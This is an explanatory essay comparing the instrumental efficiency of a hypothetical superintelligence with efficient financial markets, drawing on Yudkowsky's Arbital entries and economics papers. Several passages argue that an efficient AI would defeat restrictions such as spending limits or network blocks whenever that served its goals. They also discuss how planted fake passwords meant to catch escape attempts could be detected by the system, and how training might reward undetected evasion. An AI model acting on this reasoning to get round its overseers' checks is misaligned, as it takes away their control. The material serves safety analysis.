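# Instrumental efficiency of superintelligence and the comparison with efficient markets

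## What it means to be efficient relative to someone

In AI safety research, an agent is instrumentally efficient relative to an observer if the observer cannot name an option that would serve the agent's own goals better than the one it takes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses the term by analogy with efficient markets, where an ordinary trader cannot foresee large errors in heavily traded prices. The idea bears on whether designers can count on an AI system not to defeat a restriction, such as a spending limit or a blocked part of a network, when defeating it would help the system do slightly better at its task.

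People often pass up small advantages out of laziness or habit, or because they never notice them. It is much less clear that a superintelligence would. In its discussion of highly advanced AI, *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 definition of a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in nearly every domain of interest.

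That definition doesn't specify what such an intellect would want. Bostrom agrees with David Hume that skill at choosing means is compatible with any final end, whereas Derek Parfit and Peter Singer hoped that the capacity for reason might bring moral insight. Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell also argue that a highly capable system would tend to protect itself and acquire resources, because both are useful for so many goals. If they are right, restricting either one would hinder the system even if its goal were quite dull, so the system would have something to gain by defeating the restriction.

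The expected utility of an option is the average value of its outcomes to the agent, weighted by their probabilities. For an agent that cares only about the number of paperclips in the world, a plan with an even chance of making 100 paperclips or none has an expected utility of 50. In finance, a mispricing is a gap between an asset's price and the value of what it pays out. Arbitrage means buying something where it is cheap and selling it, or an equivalent, where it is expensive, which tends to push the two prices together.

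### Estimates and choices

Yudkowsky set out the definitions in *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. The entry is undated, but the mid-2010s is a reasonable guess, because a companion entry, *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents*, uses a "2015-era chess engine" as its modern example, and a neighbouring one, Yudkowsky's *Sufficiently advanced Artificial Intelligence*, dates from January 2017. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated the idea under the heading *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence* in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They call the general property relative efficiency. An agent is efficient relative to an observer within some domain if the observer cannot predict the agent's errors there.

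An agent is epistemically efficient relative to an observer if the observer cannot predict the direction in which the agent's estimates are wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with visiting aliens whose science is millennia ahead of ours. If we asked the aliens how many hydrogen atoms the Sun contains, they would not get the number exactly right, but we could not tell whether their estimate was too high or too low. It would be strange, for example, to predict that they will guess about 10 percent too low because they will probably overlook how light hydrogen atoms are. If that point occurs to us, it can occur to them, and they will have already corrected for it.

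"Which way" here means which way on average. An estimate might be slightly too high nine times in ten and much too low the tenth time. An observer could know this and still be unable to improve on the estimate, because any across-the-board correction would do as much harm in the tenth case as good in the other nine. Yudkowsky's Arbital entry gives a financial example, in which someone makes steady money by selling options (contracts that can oblige the seller to pay out if a price moves far enough) and a sensible onlooker suspects that a rare disaster will eventually wipe out the gains. So an agent is epistemically efficient relative to an observer, roughly, if the observer adopts the agent's estimate as their own best estimate once they hear it.

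Instrumental efficiency applies the same idea to choices. Yudkowsky defines an agent as instrumentally efficient relative to an observer in a domain if the agent's strategy always achieves at least as much utility, or expected utility, by the agent's own preferences, as the best strategy the observer can think of in that domain.

The comparison with markets is looser here, as Yudkowsky acknowledges. A well-traded market is a good model of epistemic efficiency because a price is a kind of estimate, but a price is not a choice between plans. Nobody knows how to spend a hundred million dollars on a liquid market to design a nuclear power plant and be confident that the result would be at least as good as every design people had already proposed. For choices, both the Arbital entry and the supplement use chess as the example instead.

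The supplement's main case is Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion. When Carlsen makes a move that looks bad to an amateur, the amateur looks at the board again to see what they missed. Carlsen is instrumentally efficient relative to most human players because they cannot, unaided, find a better move than the one he made. He is not efficient relative to Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, because he may well make losing moves against it and the program can find better ones.

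Being better than someone is not enough to be efficient relative to them. As Yudkowsky and Soares point out, a moderately stronger opponent will usually beat you but will still make blunders that you correctly recognise as blunders. The gap has to be so wide that when a move looks bad to you, it is sensible to doubt your own analysis. A chess program from 1985 could lose to a decent amateur and might have visible quirks, such as moving its queen more often than winning required. A person who said "it likes to move its queen" could be describing a real, predictable error. By 2015, according to the time-machine entry, an ordinary player without a computer's help could no longer find any such quirk, and could explain a move only by saying that it probably helped to win the game.

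### What the definition lets an observer predict

It helps to write the definition down a little more exactly. What follows is a gloss on Yudkowsky's wording, which contains no formula. Let *a* be the option the agent chose, and let *b* be any option that the observer can name and that was open to the agent in the same domain. Write U for the agent's utility and E for the observer's expectation. The agent is instrumentally efficient relative to the observer if, for every such *b*,

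E(U(*b*) | the agent chose *a*) ≤ E(U(*a*) | the agent chose *a*).

This means that once the observer learns what the agent chose, no option the observer can name looks better for the agent than the chosen one. The condition after the vertical bar is the most important part, because the choice is itself evidence. An amateur may sincerely believe, before Carlsen moves, that taking the bishop is his best option, but should drop that belief after seeing him decline to take it.

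The test uses the observer's expectation. If it used the agent's own, a deluded agent could pass by acting on its delusions. An agent convinced that paperclips grow on trees might plant orchards, and given its beliefs that would be the best available plan, but the observer can see that the orchards will produce no paperclips. Using the observer's expectation also makes the two kinds of efficiency hard to separate in practice, because an agent whose beliefs contain errors that an observer can foresee will eventually make choices that the observer can foresee to be worse than some alternative.

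Yudkowsky applies the definition to an imaginary AI that wants only to maximise the number of paperclips. Suppose someone predicts that this AI will follow plan X, which would yield some expected number of paperclips, and after five minutes' thought we come up with plan Y, which would yield more. We can conclude that the AI will not follow X, unless Y has a flaw we missed or X is better than it looks. We cannot conclude that it will follow Y, since there may be a third plan, better than both, that we haven't thought of.

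An example with made-up numbers shows how this fits with the inequality. Suppose plan X is sure to make 100 paperclips. Plan Y will make 120 if it works as we imagine, but we allow a 10 percent chance that it has a hidden flaw, in which case it will make only 50. Before the AI chooses, we therefore expect Y to make 113 on average, which beats X. Suppose also that these are the only two plans and the AI can tell whether the flaw exists. We should then expect it to choose Y, with 90 percent confidence. If it chooses X instead, we should conclude that the flaw is real and Y would make only 50, not that the AI blundered. X now looks better to us, which is all that the definition requires, even though Y looked better before the choice.

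Yudkowsky recommends dropping the qualifications in conversation and just saying that a paperclip maximiser wouldn't do X because Y would produce more paperclips. He wants to avoid giving undue attention to the unlikely case in which X is secretly brilliant. That seems fair when Y is simple and obviously works. It is riskier when Y is a complicated plan in an unfamiliar setting, because the chance that we have missed a flaw may then be well over 10 percent, and the shorthand hides that uncertainty.

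The supplement also illustrates this with the film *Avengers: Age of Ultron*, in which a supposedly brilliant AI decides to wipe out life on Earth by attaching rockets to a city, lifting it into the sky and dropping it. Yudkowsky and Soares asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model available in 2024, whether the villain had any more effective methods, and it produced a long list that included an engineered virus. The film's plot depends on an AI missing improvements that much of the audience could suggest. Anyone who forecasts a superintelligence's behaviour by imagining a plan like this is forecasting the behaviour of something less intelligent.

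The same reasoning applies to a restriction. Let X be "work within the restriction" and Y be "defeat it", and suppose that Y would serve the system's goals better even after accounting for the effort, the risk of getting caught and every other drawback. Someone who still expects an instrumentally efficient system to comply is then predicting an error, which by definition nobody in the observer's position can do. A consistent case for compliance has to show that defeating the restriction has greater drawbacks than it appears to, or that complying serves the system's goals better than it appears to. "It's hardly worth the trouble" can be a good argument of this kind, but only if the trouble is real for the system in question and outweighs the gain from defeating the restriction.

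Any positive net gain violates the inequality, whether it is a thousandth of a paperclip or a million paperclips, though the definition doesn't settle whether a real agent would respond to very small differences. If the net gain is exactly zero, the agent may choose either option, because the definition requires only that the chosen option be at least as good as the alternatives.

### What the claim leaves out

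An efficient agent need not be anywhere near all-knowing. The time-machine entry pictures a paperclip maximiser as a device that looks ahead to the future following each possible output and emits whichever output leads to the most paperclips. This picture is meant to stop people from imagining a mind they could persuade, for example by arguing that humans are more useful as trading partners than as raw material. But Arbital states that the device is more powerful than any bounded superintelligence. It could produce a 4096-bit encryption key instantly, because it would see which string of digits works. A real agent has to compute its answers, and some computations are out of reach. Such an agent can make large mistakes and still be efficient relative to us if we could not have pointed them out.

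A claim of efficiency is always relative to an observer, and it sets a minimum for the agent's performance but no maximum. Yudkowsky notes that an agent efficient relative to humans must be able to consider any useful strategy that humans can consider. It may also consider many others. So a security engineer who can't think of a way past a barrier can't infer from the definition whether the agent could find one.

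Efficiency is also relative to a domain. Stockfish's efficiency at chess relative to an amateur is no evidence that it can run a shop. Yudkowsky uses "efficient" without qualification only for an agent that is efficient relative to all of humanity in every domain, and adds that such an agent would almost surely be superintelligent. The converse, that a highly intelligent agent would be efficient, needs a separate argument.

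The definition also covers only options that the agent has. If a system has no physical means of defeating a restriction, failing to defeat it doesn't make the system inefficient. The standard for comparing options is the agent's own preferences, which may not be the ones its designers intended. A system that values respecting the restriction more than the extra paperclips it could gain makes no mistake by forgoing them. Efficiency is a measure of how well an agent pursues what it wants, so we have to find out what it wants in some other way.

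Yudkowsky disagrees with people who describe companies as existing superintelligences, because companies make mistakes that outsiders can see. If someone claims that a firm could do 10 percent better by its own measure of success, we have no general reason to dismiss the claim. Share prices commonly jump when a company fires its chief executive or abandons a policy that many traders had recognised as a mistake for years. Those traders knew better than the company, but the mistake persisted because it was inexploitable, meaning that they had no way to profit from correcting it.

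One commenter on the Arbital entry objected that this emphasis is misplaced, because an AI does not suddenly become dangerous or economically valuable when it becomes smarter than humans in every way. The commenter argued that efficiency is sufficient for many interesting effects but necessary for almost none of them. A defender of the concept conceded in reply that it is "often overpowered as an assumption for the conclusion being offered", but maintained that efficiency is very plausible to expect given enough cognitive power. The objection seems right about restrictions on an AI. A system can make plenty of mistakes that its designers foresee and still find its way around a particular barrier, much as a mediocre chess player can spot one good move. Designers who want to rely on a system's shortcomings therefore need evidence that it will fail at that particular barrier, not just that it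 blunders elsewhere.

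## How trading removes foreseeable errors from prices

A heavily traded price has few foreseeable errors because anyone who spots one can make money by trading on it, and the trading moves the price. Suppose a share sells for $10 and a trader works out that it is worth $12, meaning that $12 is the average of what it might eventually pay out. (This ignores interest and any reward for taking risks.) She starts buying. Only a limited number of owners will sell at $10, so she soon has to offer more. Say every thousand shares she buys push the price up by 10 cents.

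Her first thousand shares cost $10.00 each, for an expected profit of $2.00 a share. The next thousand cost $10.10 each, for an expected profit of $1.90. For the twentieth thousand, she pays $11.90 a share and expects to earn 10 cents. The price then reaches $12 and she stops. Her expected profit totals $21,000, and her buying has removed the opportunity. Someone who arrives later finds a price of $12 and can't predict whether it will rise or fall on average. The price may still be badly wrong. If the share has an even chance of paying $20 or $4, a price of $12 is certain to be off by $8, but nobody knows in which direction.

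Costs change where she stops. With a fee of 30 cents a share, she stops at $11.70 because the gross gain on another share would only cover the fee. The price is then still wrong by 30 cents. A cost that comes before any trading can leave a larger error. If it takes $25,000 of research to discover what the share is worth, nobody will spend that to earn $21,000, and the whole $2 error remains.

### The efficient market hypothesis

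The economist Paul Samuelson put this reasoning into mathematical form in 1965, in *Proof that Properly Anticipated Prices Fluctuate Randomly*. He was thinking about futures, which are contracts to trade something like wheat at a later date for a price agreed now. His starting assumption, as Eugene Fama (1970), in *Efficient Capital Markets*, describes it, is that today's futures price equals the expected value of the wheat when the contract ends, given everything traders know today. It follows that

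E(tomorrow's price | what traders know today) = today's price.

Today's best estimate of a price should equal the average of the estimates that tomorrow's news could produce, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a crop report due tomorrow is equally likely to put the expected price of wheat at $4 or at $6. Today's price should then be $5. If it were $4.80, buyers could expect to gain 20 cents overnight, and their buying would close the gap. *The Predictability of Asset Returns* (Hu, 2017) quotes Samuelson's summary that if people could be sure a price was going to rise, "it would have already risen". When the report comes out, the price rises or falls by a dollar, but this doesn't mean that the previous day's price was a mistake.

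Fama called a market efficient if its prices always "fully reflect" available information. The claim that real markets are like this is the efficient market hypothesis, and it has three forms, depending on which information we mean:

- In the weak form, prices reflect everything in the record of past prices, so nobody can profit by studying charts.
- In the semi-strong form, they also reflect whatever is obviously public, such as earnings announcements.
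- In the strong form, they reflect private information too, so even a company's own executives have no advantage.

Fama regarded the strong form as an extreme benchmark and reported exceptions to it. Corporate insiders often knew things that the market did not, as did stock exchange specialists, who could see other people's unfilled orders. He thought the evidence for the other two forms was good. Daily share prices showed a slight tendency to keep moving in the same direction, but profiting from it would have required so many trades that even the lowest commissions would have used up the gains.

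He also drew on Michael Jensen's study of 115 mutual funds between 1955 and 1964. On average, the funds' investors ended the period about 15 percent worse off than if they had held a mixture of the whole market and a safe asset with the same risk. Once Jensen added back all the funds' charges and his estimate of their brokerage commissions, the average difference was 0.09 percent. Before costs, then, the managers' choices did about as well as the mixture, and the costs accounted for nearly all of the investors' shortfall.

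This evidence did not settle the matter. Andrew Lo (2007), in *Efficient Markets Hypothesis*, wrote that economists had still reached no consensus after decades of work and thousands of published studies. Part of the trouble is that nobody can test the hypothesis by itself. To say that a trading rule earns too much, we need to know how much it ought to earn, and that depends on how much extra return investors require for bearing its risks. The test is whether

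actual return − fair expected return

averages zero for every rule that uses only the information in question. If it doesn't, the market may be inefficient, or we may have the wrong model of fair returns. This is the joint-hypothesis problem.

Lo describes one such dispute. In 1985 Werner De Bondt and Richard Thaler found that the New York shares that had done worst over three years tended to outperform the previous winners over the next three. This looks like a pricing error anyone could exploit by buying the losers. K. C. Chan replied in 1988 that such calculations usually ignored risk, and that the returns were consistent with an efficient market once adjusted for it. It is similarly hard to tell whether an agent has blundered, because we may be wrong about its goals.

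### A market can be hard to beat and still be wrong

If prices are right, nobody can easily beat the market, but beating it can also be hard when prices are wrong. Suppose again that a share worth $12 sells for $10, but that the gap will take ten years to close. Someone who buys now will earn about 1.8 percent a year more than a fair return. Returns on a single share can easily vary by 30 percentage points from one year to the next, so it would take roughly a thousand years of data on that share to tell this advantage from luck. An investor with many such shares could find out sooner, but only if the shares' returns varied mostly independently of one another.

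Economists have therefore tried to test directly whether prices are right. A good forecast should vary less than the thing it forecasts, because the outcome also includes surprises that the forecast missed. If share prices are good forecasts of the value of future dividends, they should vary less than that value does. In 1981 Stephen LeRoy and Richard Porter, and separately Robert Shiller, found that American share prices varied far more. Shiller concluded that the efficient-market hypothesis must be false. But this test also faces the joint-hypothesis problem. As Lo explains, critics showed that the same pattern could arise in an efficient market if managers smooth out dividends or investors dislike risk.

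Crashes are weaker evidence against market efficiency than they seem. The economist John Cochrane, in Chicago Booth's *Eugene Fama Efficient Markets and the Nobel Prize*, points out that efficient markets can crash as long as nobody could have predicted the crash from available information. Steady profits without risk would be much better evidence.

### Why some error has to remain

Economists tell an old joke about an economist who walks past a $100 bill on the pavement, explaining that if it were real, someone would already have picked it up. If everyone reasoned that way, nobody would pick up the bill.

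The trader in the example faces a version of this problem. She made money because people sold to her at $10.50 and $11. If they had reasoned that such an eager buyer must know something, they would have held out for $12, and her research would have been a waste of money. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz modeled this problem in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980). If prices already reveal costly information, nobody has a reason to pay for it, and if nobody pays, prices can't reveal it.

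Their model has a safe asset with a known return and a risky asset that pays

u = θ + ε.

Here θ (theta) is the part of the payout that research can uncover, at a cost of *c*, and ε (epsilon) is the part that nobody can know in advance. The traders start out alike, and each decides whether to pay for the research. Those who pay observe θ and buy more when it is high relative to the price. The others see only the price, but they know from experience how prices relate to payouts, so they take a high price as a sign that θ is high. The sign is imperfect because the supply of the risky asset also varies at random, and they can't observe it. A high price may mean that the informed traders have good news, or only that few shares are for sale.

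As more traders pay for research, the price reveals more and paying becomes less worthwhile. The market settles when informed and uninformed traders are equally well off, after counting the cost of the research. Grossman and Stiglitz assume normal distributions and a constant degree of risk aversion, *a*. With those assumptions, the two groups are equally well off when

Var(u | price) / Var(u | θ) = e^(2ac).

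Var is the variance, a measure of how uncertain the payout still is. So a trader who relies on the price has to be more uncertain than one who did the research, by exactly enough to justify the bill. Let *n* be the variance of θ divided by the variance of ε, and let ρ be the correlation between the price and θ. The condition then becomes

1 − ρ² = (e^(2ac) − 1) / n.

The left-hand side is the share of the variation in θ that the price fails to reveal. Suppose *n* is 1, so that research can uncover half of the variation in the payout. If *a* times *c* is 0.05, the price fails to reveal about 10.5 percent. If research becomes ten times cheaper, that falls to about 1 percent. When research is cheap, then, the remaining error is roughly proportional to its cost. At the other extreme, once *a* times *c* reaches about 0.35, nobody does any research and the price reveals nothing about θ. (The formula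 applies only while some traders pay and others don't. Below a certain cost, everyone pays.)

The random supply doesn't appear in the formula. More randomness hides more of what the informed traders know, but it also makes research more profitable, so more traders pay for it, and in this model the two effects cancel exactly. With no randomness, the market has no equilibrium if research is cheap enough to be worth buying when nobody else has it. As soon as anyone pays, the price reveals everything the research found, so each buyer would rather stop paying. Once they all stop, research is worth buying again. Grossman and Stiglitz call the normal outcome, in which prices keep enough error to make research worth paying for, "an equilibrium degree of disequilibrium".

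Not every market must have some error in its prices. *On the Possibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Vives, 2014) describes a market in which prices combine everyone's information efficiently and traders still pay for research. In this model, an asset is worth somewhat different amounts to different traders, as a loan from a central bank is to banks with different needs for cash. Each trader can learn something about their own valuation from research that they can't learn from the price. This result holds only if the valuations are not too similar. Vives also cites work by Matthew Jackson in which, under particular assumptions, prices reveal everything even though research is costly, because traders take their own effect on the price into account. The argument that some error must remain is strongest for something like a widely held share, which is worth much the same to everybody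 and has too many traders for any one of them to affect the price much.

### Efficient, inexploitable and adequate

The errors that remain in Grossman and Stiglitz's account are too small to repay the cost of finding them. Other errors can be large and obvious but survive because nobody can trade against them. *Inadequate Equilibria* (Yudkowsky, 2017) uses the housing market of an imaginary town, Boomville, to distinguish efficiency from inexploitability.

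Boomville has 10,000 houses for sale and 20,000 buyers who believe house prices can only go up. There are also 10,000 fund managers who think the local oil business may collapse and bring down house prices. If houses were shares, the managers could sell them short, which means borrowing them, selling them and buying them back later at a lower price. Their selling would push the price down now. But nobody can borrow a particular house and later return an identical one. The managers can only stay out of the market, while the optimists bid against each other until half of them give up.

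The managers can foresee that house prices in Boomville will fall, so the prices are inefficient relative to them. The prices are also inexploitable, because the managers can't profit from foreseeing the fall. An underpriced house would not stay underpriced nearly as long, since anyone with money could buy it, so we should expect to find many overpriced houses and few underpriced ones. People who already own a house there are in a better position than the managers, because they can sell.

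Fees and limits can have a similar effect. At one point in the 2016 US presidential election, prices on the betting site PredictIt implied a 60 percent chance that Hillary Clinton would win, while prices on its larger rival Betfair implied 80 percent. Yudkowsky considered buying on PredictIt, where the gross gain was large in percentage terms. But with a limit of $850 on each contract, he expected to make little more than $30 after income tax and fees on profits and withdrawals, which was hardly worth the time.

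Adequacy is about whether a system gets something done, not whether a price is right. For example, a health system is adequate at saving 10,000 lives for $100,000 if no known opportunity to do so is going unused. Yudkowsky imagines a system in which researchers compete for citations and funders compete for prestige. A project that would save a great many lives but bring neither citations nor prestige will not happen, however hard researchers and funders compete. An altruistic researcher can't fix this alone because the project also needs a funder, and an altruistic funder would still need a researcher. Such a system is inadequate at saving lives, but someone who notices this has no easy way to get rich or famous from it.

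### What the mechanism requires

The cases above suggest that one requirement for trading to remove a foreseeable error is that many people search for it. Suppose that all orders for the $12 share go into a single auction, where every buyer pays the same price, and that only one trader knows what the share is worth. She does best to stop buying when the price reaches $11, because buying more would raise the price of every share she gets. If several traders know, and each chooses an order without coordinating with the rest, the remaining gap between the price and $12 is $2 divided by one more than the number of informed traders. That is 20 cents with nine traders and 2 cents with ninety-nine. Competition narrows the gap, so none of the ninety-nine needs to be cleverer than the lone trader. The market mechanism alone therefore gives no reason to expect a single agent to be efficient, however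 capable it is.

Someone must also be able to profit from correcting the error. Yudkowsky argues that the Bank of Japan created too little money for years, and that this cost the country trillions of dollars. Japanese share prices rose sharply as soon as investors learned that the bank would change course, so they had apparently understood the problem. But investors could not set the bank's policy, and none of them could collect those trillions by being right about it.

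Finally, the correction has to change the price. In 2011 a photo-sharing startup called Color Labs raised $41 million, about half of it from the investment firm Sequoia Capital. Nearly everyone discussing it on the forum Hacker News predicted that the startup would fail. It did, and Apple acquired its team for $7 million. The sceptics could not sell short the shares of a private startup, so their prediction had no effect on what Sequoia paid.

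## Whether greater intelligence removes foreseeable errors from choices

A single agent has no rival traders to correct its mistakes, so Yudkowsky bases the expectation of efficiency on its intelligence instead. In Arbital's entry on efficiency, he argues that a superintelligence could follow any reasoning that lets us foresee its mistake, so, like the aliens estimating the Sun's hydrogen, it would already have made the correction.

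The same goes for a flaw in a plan. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* is slightly more cautious and claims only that "what flaws you see yourself, it may also see". We can replace "may" with "will" only if the agent has the evidence we used, can reason as we did, actually does that reasoning, and acts on the result.

A reader's comment on the Arbital entry turns the argument into a short proof with two premises:

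1. An AI never knowingly keeps a bias, because it would correct any bias it knew about.
2. A superintelligence is by definition better than humans at predicting the errors that remain in its own predictions.

Humans could not predict any of those remaining errors. The superintelligence predicts its own errors better than humans do, so it could predict any error that they could. Because it corrects every bias it knows about, it would already have removed any such error.

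The proof applies to a choice only if the agent has considered the better plan, because an agent has no estimate to correct for a plan it never thought of. Each premise can also fail.

### Errors that an agent doesn't correct

An agent may keep a bias it knows about because correcting it costs too much. For example, an AI might plan delivery routes by a quick method, knowing that its routes are slightly too long and waste about $3 of fuel each. If a thorough search would use $5 of computing, the AI is right to keep the quick method. But a driver who knows a shortcut can name a better route for tomorrow that costs nothing extra to drive, so the AI is inefficient relative to that driver. The traders who would have had to spend $25,000 on research to earn $21,000 were in a similar position.

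Cheap, fast thinking makes foreseeable errors rarer. If an AI can do an hour's worth of human thinking for a cent, it has little reason to skip anything that one person might think of in five minutes. Efficiency relative to all of humanity is much harder to achieve, because somebody knows each shortcut and the AI can't tell in advance whose idea is worth checking.

The flaw may also lie in the part of the agent that does the correcting, which then cannot be relied on to find it. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems in modelling agents that are part of the world they act on, describes the general difficulty. Traditional models put the agent outside its environment, where it has no need to reason about its own workings, but a real agent consists of parts that "can work at cross purposes". One part might detect a bias while the part that chooses the plan never uses that information,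 or a component that reviews the agent's work might be overconfident and dismiss the evidence of its own overconfidence.

An outsider who doesn't share the flaw could foresee the resulting mistakes. But the flaw would last only if the agent failed to discover it in every other way, including comparing past forecasts with what happened and reading what outsiders have written about it. That seems unlikely for an error that affects results every day, but more plausible for rare decisions, where the agent gets little feedback.

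### Errors that a human is better placed to see

Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* defines a superintelligence as a system that outperforms every human on every cognitive problem. By that definition, a superintelligence predicts its own errors better than people do. But a particular system might not meet the definition, since many systems could be far better than people at some tasks and worse at others. If an AI were brilliant at engineering but bad at judging when a customer is lying, an ordinary salesperson could foresee some of its mistakes.

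An AI can be more accurate than a person on average and still make errors that the person can foresee. Suppose that a house's value differs from the local average for two unrelated reasons. Its location typically adds or subtracts $30,000, and the state of its foundations typically adds or subtracts $10,000. An AI knows exactly how the location affects the value but knows nothing about the foundations, while the seller knows about the foundations but can't judge the location. The AI's estimates are typically off by $10,000 and the seller's by $30,000, so the AI is much more accurate. But once the seller hears the AI's estimate, she can correct it exactly by adjusting for the foundations.

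No amount of intelligence would let the AI work out which way it was wrong about this house, because it lacks the information. To rule out foreseeable errors, we need the AI to have everything the human knows and to make full use of it. If its estimate is the average value given all that information, then

E(true value − estimate | what the human knows) = 0.

Samuelson applied the same averaging rule to prices. The claim that a superintelligence would be efficient is therefore most convincing in a form like the semi-strong efficient market hypothesis, which concerns public information.

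Designers can be in the seller's position. If they plant fake passwords to catch a system that tries to break out, they know which passwords are fake and the system may not, so they could correctly foresee that it will use one. The system could still guess that some passwords are fake and become more careful in general. It could also learn which ones are fake from how the designers behave, much as Grossman and Stiglitz's uninformed traders learn from the price, and the designers would then lose their advantage.

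### How large a lead is enough

Yudkowsky and Soares require a gap in skill so large that we doubt our own analysis when it conflicts with the agent's choice. Some made-up numbers show how large that might be. Suppose a human and an AI each estimate how plans X and Y compare, and their errors are independent. The human's estimate is typically off by 20 paperclips. If they have nothing else to go on, the best combined estimate weights each one by

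1 / (typical error)².

Suppose the human's estimates are typically off by 20 paperclips, and the AI thinks X is better than Y by 5. If the AI is typically off by 10, its estimate gets four times the weight of the human's. The human should then still prefer Y if their own analysis puts it ahead by more than 20, which would happen about 13 percent of the time. If the AI is typically off by only 2, the human's analysis would have to put Y ahead by more than 500, which is 25 times the human's typical error and would practically never happen.

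The human's estimate can more easily change the choice when the options are close. If the more accurate AI thinks X is better by only 0.1 paperclips, the combined estimate favors Y whenever the human thinks Y is better by more than 10, which would happen about 31 percent of the time. But overruling the AI gains little. Even if the human thinks Y is better by 30, the combined estimate puts Y ahead by only about 0.2 paperclips. So as long as the human knows something the AI doesn't, a growing lead in skill makes the AI's foreseeable errors smaller but doesn't eliminate them.

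### Why companies keep making known mistakes

Companies already do things that no individual could, and some writers regard them as a kind of superintelligence. Kuipers (2012) argued that corporations are artificial intelligent agents that we already share the world with. In the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025), the economist Glen Weyl said that superintelligence "is already all around us" in corporations, democracies, religions and cultures. If that's right, superintelligences do make mistakes that people can foresee.

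*Are corporations superintelligent* calls corporations superintelligent only in a limited sense. A company can design every part of a smartphone at once because people can divide that job into human-sized pieces. Similarly, the best airliner Boeing can design is probably far better than anything one of its engineers could design alone. Strategy is harder to divide. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* imagines a company the size of Microsoft playing the board game Go in 2010. It could have picked its best player, but it probably wouldn't have played much better than that person, and so would have lost to the world champion. In a real chess game, Garry Kasparov beat a team of internet users from around the world who voted on their moves.

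Companies often have efficient share prices even though their decisions aren't efficient. For example, a company might be worth $10 billion if it dropped its chief executive's favourite project, but only $9 billion because it won't. Traders who understand this will price the company at $9 billion, which is correct because it accounts for the mistake. Buying the shares earns nothing extra unless someone gets the project cancelled.

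An investor could buy 5 percent of the company and campaign against the project. Success would earn the investor $50 million, but if the campaign costs $20 million and has a one-in-three chance of working, the expected gain before costs is about $17 million. The investor therefore stays away, and the company goes on losing a billion dollars. People inside the company don't necessarily gain by speaking up either. As the Arbital page points out, an executive may put personal legal risk ahead of the company's profits. Few companies run internal prediction markets, where employees bet on questions such as whether a product will ship on time, perhaps because the results would embarrass overconfident managers.

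Prediction markets can pool people's knowledge about events that will soon be settled, but nobody has found a comparable way to pool judgement about strategy. Yudkowsky notes that if standard economics did predict that companies were instrumentally efficient, we could get the best nuclear plant design humans can imagine by offering a company a well-designed contract.

These failures count against the idea that superhuman results at some tasks guarantee choices without foreseeable errors, but they are weaker evidence about a single AI. An AI that notices its own mistake can correct it without buying shares or persuading a board, and it gets the whole benefit. It may also be able to think faster than any committee and improve its own algorithms. But an AI made up of many agents with different tasks could have some of the same problems as a company, such as one agent knowing about a problem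 that another has no reason to fix.

### What could take the place of traders

In *Living in an inadequate world*, a chapter of *Inadequate Equilibria*, Yudkowsky advises working out what produces efficiency in each part of the world rather than assuming it. For an AI, training is the nearest thing to a market. Developers score a system's attempts at a task and adjust the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely, so mistakes that lower the score tend to disappear. Foreseeable mistakes are especially likely to disappear, because anyone who foresees one can tell the developers, who can then train against it.

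But training corrects only the mistakes that come up and affect the score. The score also reflects the developers' standard, while instrumental efficiency depends on the agent's own preferences. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* similarly suggests that training and economic pressure may favour a kind of goal-directedness that doesn't consist in always maximising some utility function. A system could become very good at the work that developers reward and pursue everything else haphazardly.

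If a system overlooks ways around a restriction, developers don't want to correct that mistake. They won't deliberately train against it, but they may do so by accident. If getting around the restriction raises the score and nobody notices, training will reward the attempts that succeed.

Self-review is another possible substitute. An agent can check its plan repeatedly, or draw up many plans and compare them. Suppose that each review misjudges a plan's value by a random error, typically 10 paperclips, plus an error of 8 paperclips that all the reviews share because the same system carries them out. Averaging 100 reviews cuts the random error to about 1 paperclip but leaves the shared error at 8. In a market, a few well-funded traders who don't share a common mistake can profit by trading against those who do. A hundred copies of one AI may all make the same mistake, and if one copy didn't,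 its estimate would count for only 1% of the average. Reviewers with different training would help if they made different mistakes.

Some evidence suggests that groups of AIs choose better than single ones. In *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 tasks to models in a simulated consultancy and a simulated software team. The teams' solutions had higher utility than those of single models, but the teams were also more misaligned. Because the study compared the teams with other AIs, it doesn't show how many of their remaining mistakes a person could have foreseen. The results do suggest that AIs that make better choices won't necessarily respect their designers' wishes more.

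Finally, developers compete, and customers may abandon an AI that makes obvious mistakes. This pressure targets individual errors much less precisely than trading does, because a trader can trade on one wrong price in milliseconds, while a customer has to choose among whole products and will put up with many small faults in a good one.

A calculation by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, illustrates how weak the pressure could be. In a debate with Yudkowsky on Arbital about whether an AI's goals can limit its abilities, Christiano (2015) imagined two projects racing to take over the world. Luck makes each project's productivity vary, typically by a factor of two in either direction. A project with a 5 percent handicap would still win about 48 percent of the time. Christiano added that the handicap would matter more with more competitors, or over a longer period if the luck averaged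 out. Under the same assumptions, the handicapped project would still win about 30 percent of the time if average performance over 100 independent rounds decided the winner. Such rivalry could leave a 5 percent inefficiency in place for years.

### Whether danger depends on efficiency

The commenter who wrote the longest objection in the comments on Arbital's efficiency entry accepts that companies may not be superintelligences but asks why the threshold matters. Surviving copies of the comment are unsigned, but Christiano probably wrote it, because he regularly criticized Yudkowsky on the site and the comment mentions "our disagreements about safety".

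The commenter had seen very few arguments about superintelligence that relied on epistemic efficiency, since people usually worry about systems that are smarter than humans in only some ways. The commenter thought that only one thing changes abruptly when a system becomes smarter in every way, which is how hard it is for humans to do anything useful. The commenter even thought that assuming efficiency makes the safety problem easier, presumably because designers could then stop worrying about crude misunderstandings. As a first step, the commenter was willing to assume an AI that was efficient relative to an average college graduate.

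Christiano later described a danger that fits this objection, because it doesn't require an AI whose mistakes are invisible to us. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he discussed people delegating more and more work to AI systems that don't do quite what people want. Taking the work back could be difficult, because the alternatives might be much worse and people might not be sure that anything was wrong.

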